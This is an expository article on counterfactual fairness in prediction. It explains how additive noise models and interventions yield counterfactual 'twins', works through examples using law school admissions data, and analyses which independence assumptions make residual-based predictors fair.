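# Additive noise models and hard interventions in counterfactually fair prediction

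## Counterfactual fairness and the causal models behind it

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for predictions about people, such as a bank's estimate of whether a borrower will repay or a university's forecast of an applicant's grades. A prediction meets the standard if the person would have received the same prediction had their race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard, with law school as its main example.

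A Black woman applies to an American law school in 1991. She scored 33 on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), when the top score was 48, and her college grade average is 3.0. The school uses a statistical model to predict her first-year grades. What would the model have predicted if she had been white?

If the applicant had been of a different race, her test score and college grades might also have been different, so changing only the race entry in her file and running the model again may not show what it would have predicted for her. On a poster about their work, Kusner and colleagues list some of the ways race can affect a school record: schools may place pupils in different classes, minority pupils may have few teachers of their own race, and teachers may expect them to misbehave. Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, followed a cohort of law students to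 the bar examination. The white students had averaged 37.5 on the LSAT and 3.26 in college, and the Black students 29.4 and 2.90. The school can't tell from these averages what this applicant would have scored, so it needs a model of how race, grades and test scores come about.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term:

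$$V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ (for "parents") are the direct causes of $V_i$ that appear in the model, and $U_i$ stands for everything else that affects $V_i$. The variables $V_i$ are endogenous, meaning that the equations determine them. The noise terms $U_i$ are exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model causes them, and the modeller specifies their probability distribution. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which may not contain loops. The descendants of a variable are the variables reached by following arrows from it.

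In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) require the noise terms to be jointly independent. Kusner and colleagues do not require this, and they let some of the noise terms correlate in one of their law school models.

With such a model one can compute what would have happened to a particular person. The procedure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps:

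1. Infer the person's noise terms from what one has observed about them (*abduction*).
2. Replace the equation for the sensitive variable, A, with a constant (*action*). This replacement is an intervention.
3. Recompute all the other variables from the altered equations, with the noise from the first step (*prediction*).

For the applicant, suppose purely for the sake of arithmetic that being Black lowers everybody's LSAT score by the average gap of 8.1 points, and that all other influences add up to a single noise term U:

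$$\text{LSAT} = 37.5 - 8.1A + U$$

with A = 1 for a Black applicant and A = 0 for a white one. She scored 33, so her U is 3.6. Now set A to 0 and keep U at 3.6, and the score becomes 41.1. This is the score of her counterfactual twin, the same woman had she been white. She beat the Black average by 3.6 points and her twin beats the white average by the same margin.

The first step gave an exact answer only because the noise is added, so subtraction recovers it. Noise often enters a model in other ways. In an example that Kusner and colleagues use, a qualified person gets a job unless the employer is prejudiced and the person belongs to the group the employer dislikes. If a member of that group is out of work, she is unqualified, met a prejudiced employer, or both, and we can't tell which from her employment status alone. We can calculate probabilities if we assume that half of all people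 are qualified and that a fifth of employers are prejudiced, independently of each other. Then 60% of her group are out of work, and 10% of the group are qualified people who met a prejudiced employer. The chance that she would have had a job as a member of the other group is therefore one in six. The counterfactual here is a probability, and it depends on the assumed proportions of qualified people and prejudiced employers.

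### The definition

Write X for the non-sensitive features (here the grades and the test score), $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, and $\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)$ for the prediction that results from the three steps when one sets A to a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any features x and any actual value a of the sensitive variable,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid A=a, X=x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid A=a, X=x)$$

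for every y and every value a′ that A can take.

Both sides of the equation condition on the applicant's real file, and only the subscript differs. If the predictor is a fixed formula that the school applies to the file, the left side is the prediction she received. The equation then holds only if all of her counterfactual twins receive the same prediction.

Counterfactual fairness does not require equal predictions for people with equal scores. Under the toy equation above, a white applicant who also scored 33 has U = −4.5. A predictor that uses only U is counterfactually fair, and if higher U goes with better grades, it rates the Black applicant above the white one despite their identical scores. Kusner and colleagues work through a similar case and see no contradiction, because the definition compares a person with her counterfactual self, not with someone else who has the same score.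 A reader who thinks equal scores should earn equal predictions will probably object to this standard, even if they accept the algebra.

"Counterfactual Fairness" also considers a weaker requirement, that the rate of favourable predictions be the same whether A is set to a for everybody or to a′ for everybody. The paper's objection is that this constrains only an average, so a predictor could satisfy it while treating half the population much worse because of their race and the other half much better.

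A predictor satisfies the full definition if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A. If W is such a variable, changing A alters none of the equations or noise terms that W depends on, so W has the same value for a and a′. The same is true of any function of such variables.

The noise terms are non-descendants of A, since nothing in the model causes them. The converse of the lemma is false, because a predictor can use a descendant of A and still be counterfactually fair if the influence of A cancels out. The causes of A are also non-descendants, so a school could use the race of an applicant's mother and remain counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to an incomplete list of sensitive variables, which should normally include the mother's race if it includes the applicant's.

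### Why deleting the sensitive variable is not enough

Leaving A out of the inputs to prevent discrimination, an approach called fairness through unawareness, can make a fair prediction unfair. Kusner and colleagues show this with an example from car insurance.

An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group buy red cars more often too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let U be aggressiveness and X the preference for red cars, with

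$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

where none of the coefficients is zero and A and U are uncorrelated, with variances $v_A$ and $v_U$. If the insurer regresses Y on X alone, it gets the predictor $\lambda X$ with

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U}$$

which is not zero. Now change a driver's race from a to a′ and hold their aggressiveness fixed. X moves by $\alpha(a'-a)$, and the prediction moves by $\lambda\alpha(a'-a)$. The insurer never looked at race and charges for it anyway.

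If the insurer regresses Y on both X and A, the result is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U$$

With race (A) among the inputs, the regression can subtract race's contribution to the choice of car (X), leaving only aggressiveness. A cancels out, so the predictor is fair although X is a descendant of A.

Putting A back in works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it does not work in general. Suppose instead that a university predicts its students' success after graduation, and that gender discrimination affects this success directly, so that $Y = \gamma U + \eta A$. A regression on X and A reproduces this equation exactly, including the term $\eta A$, so the prediction changes with gender. A similar problem arises when A affects the outcome through X. Segregation has sorted people into neighbourhoods by race, and the police make more arrests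 where they put more officers, so a regression that predicts arrests from race and neighbourhood also captures the effect of the policing.

### The law school data

The law school example is closer to these last cases than to the red car, because race may affect first-year grades as well as the earlier record. The data come from Wightman's study, which the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) funded after rumours spread that very few minority graduates were passing the bar examination. Nobody had national figures to check the rumours against. Of the 172 law schools LSAC invited, 163 took part. About 40,000 students entered law school in fall 1991, and 27,478 of them both filled in the first questionnaire and agreed to release their records.

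Researchers on fairness use cut-down versions of this file. The version in Kusner and colleagues has 21,790 students and five variables that matter here:

| Variable | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Race | sensitive variable (part of A) |
| Sex | sensitive variable (part of A) |
| College grade average (GPA) | feature (part of X) |
| LSAT score | feature (part of X) |
| First-year average grade in law school (FYA) | outcome to predict (Y) |

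The first-year grade is standardised and ranges from −3.35 to 3.48, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Most of the students are white. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) describes a slightly larger version with 22,407 records, in which 88.2% of the students are white, 6% African-American and 4% Asian, and 44% are women. All the students had enrolled at a law school, so the data contain no rejected applicants. The data are more than thirty years old but remain a standard benchmark, and *FairAgent* (2025) used them recently.

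Kusner and colleagues assume a graph in which race and sex each have an arrow to GPA, LSAT and FYA. No arrow enters race or sex, and none connects the three academic variables. These are assumptions, and one could reasonably add an arrow from college grades to the LSAT score, for instance, on the theory that what students learn in college helps them on the test.

### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each of which assumes more than the one before.

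Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A, so the modeller needs to know only which variables come after A in the causal order. But Zuo and colleagues point out that the true graph is often unknown and that observational data may not settle whether a given feature is a descendant of A. They also show that one can proceed as if the graph were fully known when A has no causes in it. A more common problem is that hardly any features are non-descendants of A. In the law school graph, both GPA and LSAT are descendants of race and sex, so Level 1 leaves the school with no features to predict from.

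Level 2 adds a latent (unmeasured) variable and assumes a distribution for it. In the law school example, this variable is the student's "knowledge", K, which follows a standard normal distribution, is independent of race and sex, and affects GPA, LSAT and FYA. GPA and FYA are each normally distributed around their own weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex. LSAT follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the exponential of another such sum. One can then infer the likely values of K from a student's race, sex and scores, and a predictor that uses only K is fair if the model is right.

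Kusner and colleagues also used the same fitted Level 2 model to test other predictors. They treated the model as the truth, generated student records with the actual and with a swapped race or sex, and compared the predicted first-year grades. Swapping race between Black, Asian or Mexican and white shifted the predictions of a predictor that uses every variable and, to a lesser extent, those of one that leaves out race and sex. Swapping sex made almost no difference, because the fitted effects of sex on GPA and LSAT were very weak. On these data too, then, deleting A does not make a predictor counterfactually fair, at least if one accepts the model that generated the counterfactual records.

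The difficulty with Level 2 is that K is never observed. A student's GPA and LSAT score only narrow it down to a range, which depends on the model's choice of normal and Poisson distributions. In practice, one has to draw many random samples from this range for every student. The model also treats whatever the scores reveal about a student beyond race, sex and K as chance, so the predictor can't use it.

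Level 3 removes this difficulty by assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus an error, so the error can be found by subtracting the function's value from the variable. In the law school example, one regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex, then uses the two residuals to predict FYA. This requires no sampling and no guess about the distribution of a latent variable. Level 3 does assume that the errors are independent of race and sex, though they may correlate with one another.

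An applicant's counterfactual score depends on assumptions that data cannot test. Suppose the noise in LSAT scores is symmetric around zero. In the toy equation, the noise raises or lowers a score in the same way for both races, and the white twin of the applicant with 33 points scores 41.1. In a rival equation, the noise has the opposite sign for Black applicants, so whatever would help a white applicant hurts a Black one. Her U is then −3.6 and her twin scores 33.9. The rival looks far-fetched, but it yields exactly the same distribution of scores in each group, even in an experiment that assigned race at random. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, including experimental data. They advise treating the untestable part of a model as a conjecture, open to revision when somebody measures a previously hidden variable.

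## What additive noise assumes and why it makes counterfactuals easy to compute

The equations of Level 3 form an additive noise model, in which every variable equals a function of its direct causes plus its own noise term:

$$V_i = f_i(pa_i) + U_i$$

In a general structural causal model, the noise can enter $f_i$ in any way, but in an additive noise model it is simply added to the function's output. The function may be nonlinear, and its causes may interact, so that college grades, for example, affect test scores more in one group than in another. But the effect of a cause can't depend on the variable's own noise. Suppose two applicants have the same race and college average but different LSAT scores. If we change both applicants' race to the same new value and hold their college averages fixed, both LSAT scores change by the same number of points.

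Definitions of additive noise models differ on whether the noise terms must be independent. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) requires all of them to be jointly independent, while *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) does not. If the functions are known, computing a counterfactual requires only that the noise be additive, but estimating the functions from data also requires some independence assumption.

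### From a person to their twin

Take a single feature X whose only cause is A, so that $X = f(A) + U$, and a person with A = a and X = x. Abduction gives the noise, $u = x - f(a)$. Action sets A to a′. Prediction puts the same noise back into the equation, which gives the twin:

$$x' = x - f(a) + f(a')$$

For instance, let $X = 2A + U$ and take a person with a = 1 and x = 5. Their noise is 5 − 2 = 3, so their twin with A = 0 has X = 0 + 3 = 3. Someone with a = 1 and x = 9 has noise 7 and a twin at 7. Changing A from 1 to 0 lowers X by 2 for everyone in the group. If a′ = a, the two function values cancel and the formula returns x, so the person's features stay the same.

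De Lara and colleagues apply this to the law school data, using a linear model in which race shifts the LSAT score and the college average by constant amounts. Adding these constants to a Black student's scores gives the student's white twin, and subtracting them from a white student's scores gives the student's Black twin. Because the shift is the same even for students near the top of the scale, some twins have a college average above the maximum of 4.0.

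If one feature causes another, we have to recompute the features in causal order. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, assume that race affects the college average G, and that race and G both affect the LSAT score L:

$$G = f_G(A) + U_G, \qquad L = f_L(A, G) + U_L$$

They fit the functions, compute everybody's noise, replace A with a′ in every equation, and then recompute whatever A affects, directly or indirectly. The twin's values are

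$$g' = g - f_G(a) + f_G(a'), \qquad \ell' = \ell - f_L(a, g) + f_L(a', g')$$

The formula for ℓ′ contains g′, so the grades have to come first.

Consider again the applicant with a college average of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 33. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that

$$G = 3.26 - 0.36A + U_G, \qquad L = 21.2 + 5G - 6.3A + U_L$$

with A = 1 for a Black applicant. If the noise averages zero in each group, these numbers reproduce the group averages in Wightman's study. The equation for G predicts 2.90 for her, so $U_G = 0.10$. The equation for L predicts 29.9, so $U_L = 3.1$. Now set A to 0. Her twin's college average is 3.26 + 0.10 = 3.36, and her twin's LSAT score is 21.2 + 5 × 3.36 + 3.1 = 41.1. Had we left her grades at 3.0, we would have got 39.3 and missed the 1.8 points that reach the test score by way of college.

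The earlier toy equation, which ignored grades, also gave 41.1. The results agree because everything here is linear, so the direct effect of 6.3 points and the indirect effect of 1.8 points add up to 8.1 for every applicant. If $f_L$ were curved, the indirect effect, and therefore the total gain, would depend on each applicant's grades.

### Why no sampling is needed

Subtraction leaves only one possible value for the noise, so each person has a single twin for each value of A. Unlike in the hiring example, we don't have to weigh several possibilities by their probabilities, so we don't need to know how the noise is distributed.

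A latent-variable model such as Level 2 has none of these advantages, so it needs many samples of each student's knowledge. Kusner and colleagues draw these samples from the posterior distribution, the distribution of knowledge given the student's record, and fit the predictor to a dataset that pairs each sample with a copy of that record. For a new applicant, they average the predictor's outputs over samples of her knowledge.

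Suppose $X = 2A + K + E$, where K is knowledge and E is luck on the day of the test. For a person with a = 1 and x = 5, we know that K + E = 3, but we can't separate the two by subtraction. If K and E are independent and both standard normal, the posterior for K has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. If the variance of E is half as large, the mean rises to 2. Our estimate of this person's knowledge therefore depends on the variance we assume for luck. The additive approach avoids this assumption by treating K + E as a single noise term, equal to 3, and using all of it as an input to the predictor, so the input includes luck as well as knowledge.

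*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) deliberately gives up the single twin. It draws new noise for the features in the counterfactual world instead of reusing the person's actual noise, so each person has a distribution of possible twins. As a result, setting A to its actual value may not give back the actual person. In the equation X = 2A + U, someone with a = 1 and x = 5 would get 2 plus a new draw of U, which need not equal 5.

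### The general condition

Additivity is sufficient for a unique twin but not necessary. De Lara and colleagues identify the property that does the work. In any model without causal loops, one can substitute the equations into each other until the features depend only on A and their own noise, $X = F(A, U_X)$. Write $f_a(u)$ for $F(a, u)$, the features that noise u produces when A is fixed at a. The condition is that each $f_a$ is injective: with A fixed, different noise always produces different features. One can then run the function backwards, and

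$$x' = f_{a'}\big(f_a^{-1}(x)\big)$$

Researchers call such a model invertible, meaning that noise and features determine each other once A is fixed. Invertibility restricts only the equations for the features. The equation for A can be anything, because we observe the person's A and then overwrite it.

The twin formula for additive noise is a special case of a method that works whenever we can recover a person's noise from their observed data. The method also works, with division in place of subtraction, for a model in which being male multiplies every salary by 1.2. It fails in the hiring example because people with different noise values can all be out of work. For the same reason, we can never recover a continuously varying noise term from a yes-or-no feature.

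Invertibility guarantees that each person has exactly one counterfactual twin, but it does not guarantee that the twin is the right one. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows this with an imaginary medical trial that assigns doses between 0 and 10 at random. Health at dose $t$ is normally distributed with mean $m(t) = 10\sin(\pi t/14)$ and variance 1. A patient, Alice, received dose 4 and scored 5, when the average at that dose is 7.8. The counterfactual question is what she would have scored at dose 6, where the average is 9.7.

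| Assumption about Alice's noise | Her score at dose 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Added in the same way at every dose | 6.9 |
| Sign reversed at doses above 5 | 12.6 |
| Related but not identical at the two doses | spread around 8.0 |

The scores follow from De Lara's three models, which have the same causal graph and predict the same results for the trial, however many patients it enrols. The first two are invertible. The sign reversal is the same one used in the rival LSAT equation.

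Additive noise adds the assumption of rank preservation. If the noise has the same distribution at every dose, a patient who does worse than 90% of people at one dose would do worse than 90% at any other. De Lara considers this a legitimate and intuitive choice, but stresses that neither observation nor experiment can confirm it, and complains that researchers rarely discuss it. People who accept this assumption could state it openly. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) does so, and proves that rank preservation is strictly, though only slightly, weaker than the assumptions earlier work used to identify individual counterfactuals.

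For the law school applicant, rank preservation means that a Black student who beat most other Black students would also have beaten most white students had she been white. This may well be true on average, but it is less obviously true of every student. Some, for example, may have done well because of a programme that admitted only minority students.

### Finding the direction of causation is a different task

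Kilbertus and colleagues credit the additive noise model to Hoyer and colleagues, who developed it to find out from data which of two variables causes the other. Hoyer and colleagues' results are strong, but I think they offer very little support for counterfactuals computed with the same equations.

 They concern which way an arrow points, whereas a counterfactual depends on what each person's noise would have done under a different cause.

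Hoyer and colleagues use additive noise to infer causal direction. If y = f(x) + n, with the noise n independent of x, then the residuals from regressing y on x will be independent of x, but the residuals from regressing x on y will usually depend on y. Their method fits both regressions, tests whether each set of residuals is independent of the input, and accepts the direction that passes. If both pass, the method can't determine the direction. If neither passes, the true relationship is more complicated than the model allows.

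Their main theorem explains why usually only one direction passes. For smooth functions and probability densities that are positive everywhere, a backward model with independent additive noise exists only if f, the distribution of x and the distribution of the noise together satisfy a particular differential equation. For a given f and noise distribution, apart from degenerate cases, the log densities of x that allow a backward model lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all possible log densities is infinite-dimensional.

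The best-known exception is the linear model with normally distributed (Gaussian) variables. If x and y both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

$$y = \rho x + n \quad\text{and}\quad x = \rho y + \tilde{n}$$

describe the same data equally well, each with independent normal noise. When x and the noise are both normal, only a linear f allows this.

Hoyer and colleagues tried the method on real data where the causal direction is known. A small p-value is evidence against the proposed direction. For the age and shell length of abalone, a kind of shellfish, "age causes length" had a p-value of 0.19, and the reverse had one below 10⁻¹⁵. The method chose correctly even though the variance of shell length changes with age, which means the noise is not truly additive. For data from German weather stations, "altitude causes temperature" had a p-value of only 0.017, which would have failed the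 2% threshold used in their simulations, but the p-value for the reverse was far smaller, at 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The model therefore only has to fit much better in one direction than the other to identify the causal direction. Computing a counterfactual requires more than a better fit, because it applies one individual's residual at a different value of the cause. If the variance of length changes with age, a shell one centimetre longer than average at one age would probably not be one centimetre longer than average at another, and the twin formula would give the wrong length.

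Even a perfect fit would not guarantee correct counterfactuals. In De Lara's trial with the reversed sign, the noise is symmetric, so the residuals are still independent of the dose, and the test would correctly accept "dose causes health". But the twin formula would then give 6.9 for Alice, when the true answer is 12.6.

Conversely, one can compute counterfactuals even when no data could reveal the causal direction, if the graph is given. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for additive noise models with independent noise and no hidden variables, the graph and the distribution of the data together determine each individual's counterfactual. It also shows how much the counterfactual depends on the graph, using three normal variables, T, X and Y, each with variance 1 and every pair with correlation 1/2. All six causal orderings fit these data perfectly. But if a person's T is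 lowered from 1 to −1, Y doesn't change in the three orderings where Y comes before T, falls by 1 in two others, and falls by 2/3 in the last.

CAFE is a neural network that Han and colleagues trained on simulated data to output this range of answers instead of an answer based on a single graph. But every model in its training data has additive noise, so the range reflects uncertainty about the graph but not about rank preservation.

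In fairness problems, the causal direction between A and a feature is rarely in dispute, since a test score does not cause a person's race. The theorem also covers only continuous variables, which excludes race and sex as datasets usually record them. The method might help determine the causal order of features such as college grades and LSAT scores.

### Leaving out a variable can destroy additivity

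Kilbertus and colleagues mention in passing that additive noise models are not closed under marginalisation. That is, if one drops a variable from such a model, the equations for the remaining variables may no longer have additive noise.

Linear models are safe. If $M = aA + N$ and $X = bM + N'$, then leaving out M gives $X = abA + (bN + N')$, which is again a function of A plus noise. The trouble starts when the missing variable has a curved effect. Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models*, give the example

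$$X_2 = 2\tanh(5X_1) + N_2, \qquad X_3 = (X_2/2)^3 + N_3$$

where $X_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Each equation is additive. Now suppose nobody recorded $X_2$. Writing t for $\tanh(5X_1)$ and multiplying out the cube, we get

$$X_3 = t^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}t^2 N_2 + \tfrac{3}{4}t N_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}N_2^3 + N_3$$

Some terms now multiply the noise $N_2$ by functions of $X_1$. At $X_1 = 0$ those terms are zero, and $N_2$ can move $X_3$ by at most 0.016 in either direction. At $X_1 = 0.5$ the cubed term ranges from 0.40 to 1.89 depending on $N_2$. Cai and colleagues point out that a residual test can then reject the true causal direction.

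When an intermediate variable is unrecorded, a person also no longer has a single counterfactual twin. Suppose $M = 2A + N$ and $X = M^2 + N'$, with M unrecorded, and a person has A = 1 and X = 5. If N = 0 and N′ = 1, the twin with A = 0 has X = 1. But the noise could also be N = 0.2 and N′ = 0.16, and then the twin has X = 0.2. If M were recorded, two subtractions would recover N and N′. Without it, one has to weigh the possibilities by the distribution of the noise, as in a latent-variable model. Cai and colleagues do something similar when they look for causal directions. They train a neural network to infer the noise of the missing variables from the variables at the two ends of the chain.

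*Causal Inference* (2025) says that most causal paths, if not all, contain unobserved variables, and that this is a real limit on where additive noise models apply. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) extends the results on causal direction to many variables only if none is hidden and there are no feedback loops. The law school data seem vulnerable because class placement and teachers' expectations may both lie between race and the LSAT score, and the five-variable file contains neither. If either has a nonlinear effect, the equation "LSAT equals a function of race plus noise" can fail even though every step from race to the score has additive noise.

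### Why recent work keeps the assumption

Researchers still use additive noise mostly because it is convenient, and they tend to say so. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) develop a way to train predictors that treats a person and their twins as identical. They value the one-to-one match between noise and features. They also name two wider classes of model in which counterfactuals can be identified, one where the causes rescale the noise and one where a further function is applied after the noise is added, but they keep additive noise "for the sake of simplicity".

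Han and colleagues' more principled reason is that the data do not determine individual counterfactuals without some restriction on the equations. They also tested CAFE where its assumptions fail, on a simulated production line with hidden variables and non-additive noise. In the harder of two settings, CAFE correctly predicted whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force about 98% of the time, compared with 93 to 94% for simply repeating the actual result. This is encouraging, though predicting pass or fail is a lenient test of a twin's accuracy.

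Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use twins to look for discrimination in individual cases. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Her male twin has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The method compares how the bank treated women like her with how it treated men like her twin, so an error in the twin changes which men are used in the comparison. They assume additive noise to make the model invertible. They say that counterfactuals do not require this assumption, and that their method would work with any model that generates reliable counterfactuals. But they also say that the causal model has no ground truth and represents a view that experts and the affected parties agree on. Those parties would then have to agree on additive noise as well, including its implication that the woman would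 have had the same rank among men as she has among women.

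## Which independence is needed, and for what

An additive noise model specifies how noise enters an equation, but not whether the noise has the same distribution in every group. Most methods for counterfactual fairness assume that it does, and call this assumption independence. For test scores, the assumption means that, apart from the effects of race itself, Black and white applicants have the same mix of influences on their scores. "Independence" can refer to several conditions of different strengths, and one important step of the reasoning requires none of them.

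### Four conditions

Take the model in which race A affects the college average G and the LSAT score L, and grades also affect the score. The features have noise terms $U_G$ and $U_L$, together called $U_X$, and A has its own noise $U_A$. From strongest to weakest, the conditions are:

1. *Mutual independence*: $U_A$, $U_G$ and $U_L$ are all independent of one another.
2. *Joint independence*: A is independent of the pair $(U_G, U_L)$, though the two may depend on each other.
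3. *Equal means*: each noise term has the same average in every group.
4. *Zero correlation*: each noise term is uncorrelated with A, coded as a number.

If no feature causes A, each condition implies the next, but never the reverse.

Suppose some students are good at exams, which raises both their grades and their test scores, and such students are equally common in every group. Then $U_G$ and $U_L$ are correlated, so mutual independence fails, but joint independence can still hold.

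Suppose the noise in the LSAT score is +1 or −1 for white students and +3 or −3 for Black students, with both values equally likely in each group. The mean noise is the same for both groups, but A and the noise are dependent, because only a Black student can have a noise of +3.

When there are only two groups, their average noise is equal exactly when the noise is uncorrelated with the group code. With three or more groups, the averages can differ even if the correlation is zero. For example, suppose three groups of the same size are coded −1, 0 and 1, and their average noise is 1, −2 and 1. The correlation is zero because the outer groups cancel out, but the middle group's average is 3 points lower than the other two.

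A also needs to be independent of the noise terms jointly, not just of each one separately. Let $U_G$ be 1 or −1 with equal chances in both groups, and let $E$ be luck that is symmetric around zero and independent of everything else. Let $U_L$ be $U_G + E$ for white students and $-U_G + E$ for Black students. Then each noise term has the same distribution in both groups, but their joint distribution differs between the groups.

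Authors adopt different conditions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes mutual independence in its definition of a structural causal model, while Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 requires only joint independence. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) report that almost all the models they found in work on counterfactual fairness assume mutual independence, explicitly or implicitly.

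### If the equations are known, none of them

Go back to a single feature, $X = f(A) + U_X$, and suppose that we know f. A person in group a and their twin in group a′ share the same noise u, so subtracting the known function from their features x and x′ gives

$$x - f(a) = u = x' - f(a')$$

A predictor that uses only this difference therefore gives the person and the twin the same prediction. This holds however common each value of u is in each group. For example, the noise could average 0 among white applicants and −10 among Black applicants, and the predictor would still be counterfactually fair.

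### Learning the equations from data

In practice nobody knows f, so modellers estimate it by regressing X on A. With unlimited data and a fully flexible regression, the result is the average of X in each group:

$$r(a) = E[X \mid A=a] = f(a) + b(a), \qquad b(a) = E[U_X \mid A=a]$$

The regression can't separate the effect of A from the average noise of the group. A person's residual is then $u - b(a)$, and the residual of their true twin is $u - b(a')$. The twin's residual is higher by

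$$b(a) - b(a')$$

which is zero only if the two groups have the same average noise. A predictor that multiplies the residual by λ treats the person and the twin differently by λ times this amount.

Consider the applicant with an LSAT score of 33. The average gap between Black and white students is 8.1 points. Suppose that race causes only 5 of these points, and that the other 3.1 come from something that race does not cause but that differs between the groups, such as the wealth of earlier generations. The true equation is

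$$\text{LSAT} = 37.5 - 5A + U$$

where U averages 0 among white students and −3.1 among Black students. The applicant's noise is 0.5, and her true twin scores 38.0. The regression, however, attributes the whole gap to race and gives her a residual of 33 − 29.4 = 3.6. If her twin applied, the school would compute a residual of 38.0 − 37.5 = 0.5. The same woman would get a prediction based on 3.6 if she is Black and on 0.5 if she is white.

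Under this model, compensating her for the other 3.1 points as well would apply a different standard from counterfactual fairness with respect to race. The school may be right to do so, and one could defend it by treating family wealth as a sensitive variable too.

For a single feature, equal means are enough, because the regression recovers f up to a constant that is the same for the person and the twin. Zero correlation is enough only if f is a straight line in the numerical code for A and the modeller fits a straight line. In the example with three groups, a line would recover the right slope, but a flexible regression would include the group averages of 1, −2 and 1 in its estimate of f and make the predictor unfair. The zero-correlation condition is of little use for race, which has no natural numerical code.

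### Why the residuals don't reveal the error

It would be natural to check the result by comparing the residuals of the two groups. But the regression subtracts each group's own average, so the residuals average zero in every group whatever the truth is:

$$E[U_X - b(A) \mid A=a] = b(a) - b(a) = 0$$

In the LSAT example, suppose the noise for Black students has the same distribution as the noise for white students, but shifted down by 3.1 points. The residuals are then independent of race and would pass any statistical test of independence. If the school computed the applicant's twin from its own equation, it would get 41.1 instead of 38.0, find a residual of 3.6 for both women, and conclude that its predictor was fair.

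A test can detect other kinds of dependence. Kusner and colleagues point out that their assumptions imply that the residuals are independent of A, which data can contradict. But the residuals may depend on A in a way that does not make the predictor unfair. If the noise is ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other, the residuals differ in spread, and a test would reject independence. Yet the means are equal, so the regression has found f, and a predictor based on the residuals is counterfactually fair as long as the noise is additive. In the LSAT example, the test does not reject independence even though the predictor is unfair.

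### When the features' noise terms are correlated

With two features, equal means are no longer enough, but mutual independence is still more than we need. Suppose again that

$$G = f_G(A) + U_G, \qquad L = f_L(A,G) + U_L$$

and that A is jointly independent of the two noise terms, which may be correlated with each other. For simplicity, let both average zero. Regressing G on A gives $f_G$, and the residual is $U_G$. Next, regress L on A and G. Among people with A = a and G = g, the grade noise must be $g - f_G(a)$, so the regression gives

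$$E[L \mid A=a, G=g] = f_L(a,g) + E[U_L \mid A=a,\, U_G=g-f_G(a)]$$

Because of joint independence, we can drop A = a from the last term. Writing $m(u) = E[U_L \mid U_G=u]$, we get

$$E[L \mid A=a, G=g] = f_L(a,g) + m\big(g-f_G(a)\big)$$

and the residual is

$$U_L - m(U_G)$$

The regression does not recover $f_L$, because it mixes the effect of grades with the part of the test-score noise that grades predict. But the residual depends only on $U_G$ and $U_L$, which the person and the twin share, so a predictor that uses the two residuals is still fair. The twin's computed test score is also correct. We compute it by adding the residual to the fitted function at $(a', g')$. The fitted function contains $m(U_G)$ and the residual subtracts it, which leaves the true value, $f_L(a',g') + U_L$.

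The law school numbers show this. The fitted equation for the applicant's score was

$$L = 21.2 + 5G - 6.3A + \text{residual}$$

Suppose that a grade point really adds only 3 points to the LSAT score, and that the rest of the association comes from skill at exams, which makes $U_L$ equal to $2U_G$ plus independent luck. The true equation is then

$$L = 27.72 + 3G - 7.02A + U_L$$

With a college average of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 33, the applicant has $U_G = 0.10$ and $U_L = 3.3$. Her twin has a college average of 3.36 and an LSAT score of 27.72 + 10.08 + 3.3 = 41.1, the same as under the fitted equation. The residual, 3.1, is the same for both women.

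Here A must be independent of the noise terms jointly. In the earlier case, $U_L$ follows $U_G$ among white students and $-U_G$ among Black students, so the regression fits a different m for each group and the residuals in the data contain only luck. A white student with $U_G = 1$ and no luck has $U_L = 1$ and a residual of 0. Her Black twin also has $U_L = 1$, but the mean of $U_L$ among Black students with $U_G = 1$ is −1, so the twin's residual is 2. The predictor is therefore unfair, even though A is independent of each noise term separately.

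The second regression must also include A, even if the causal graph has no arrow from A to L. Without A, the regression can't compute $g - f_G(a)$, so it can't isolate the part of the grades that carries information about $U_L$. If the noise terms are correlated, omitting A will usually make the residual change with A.

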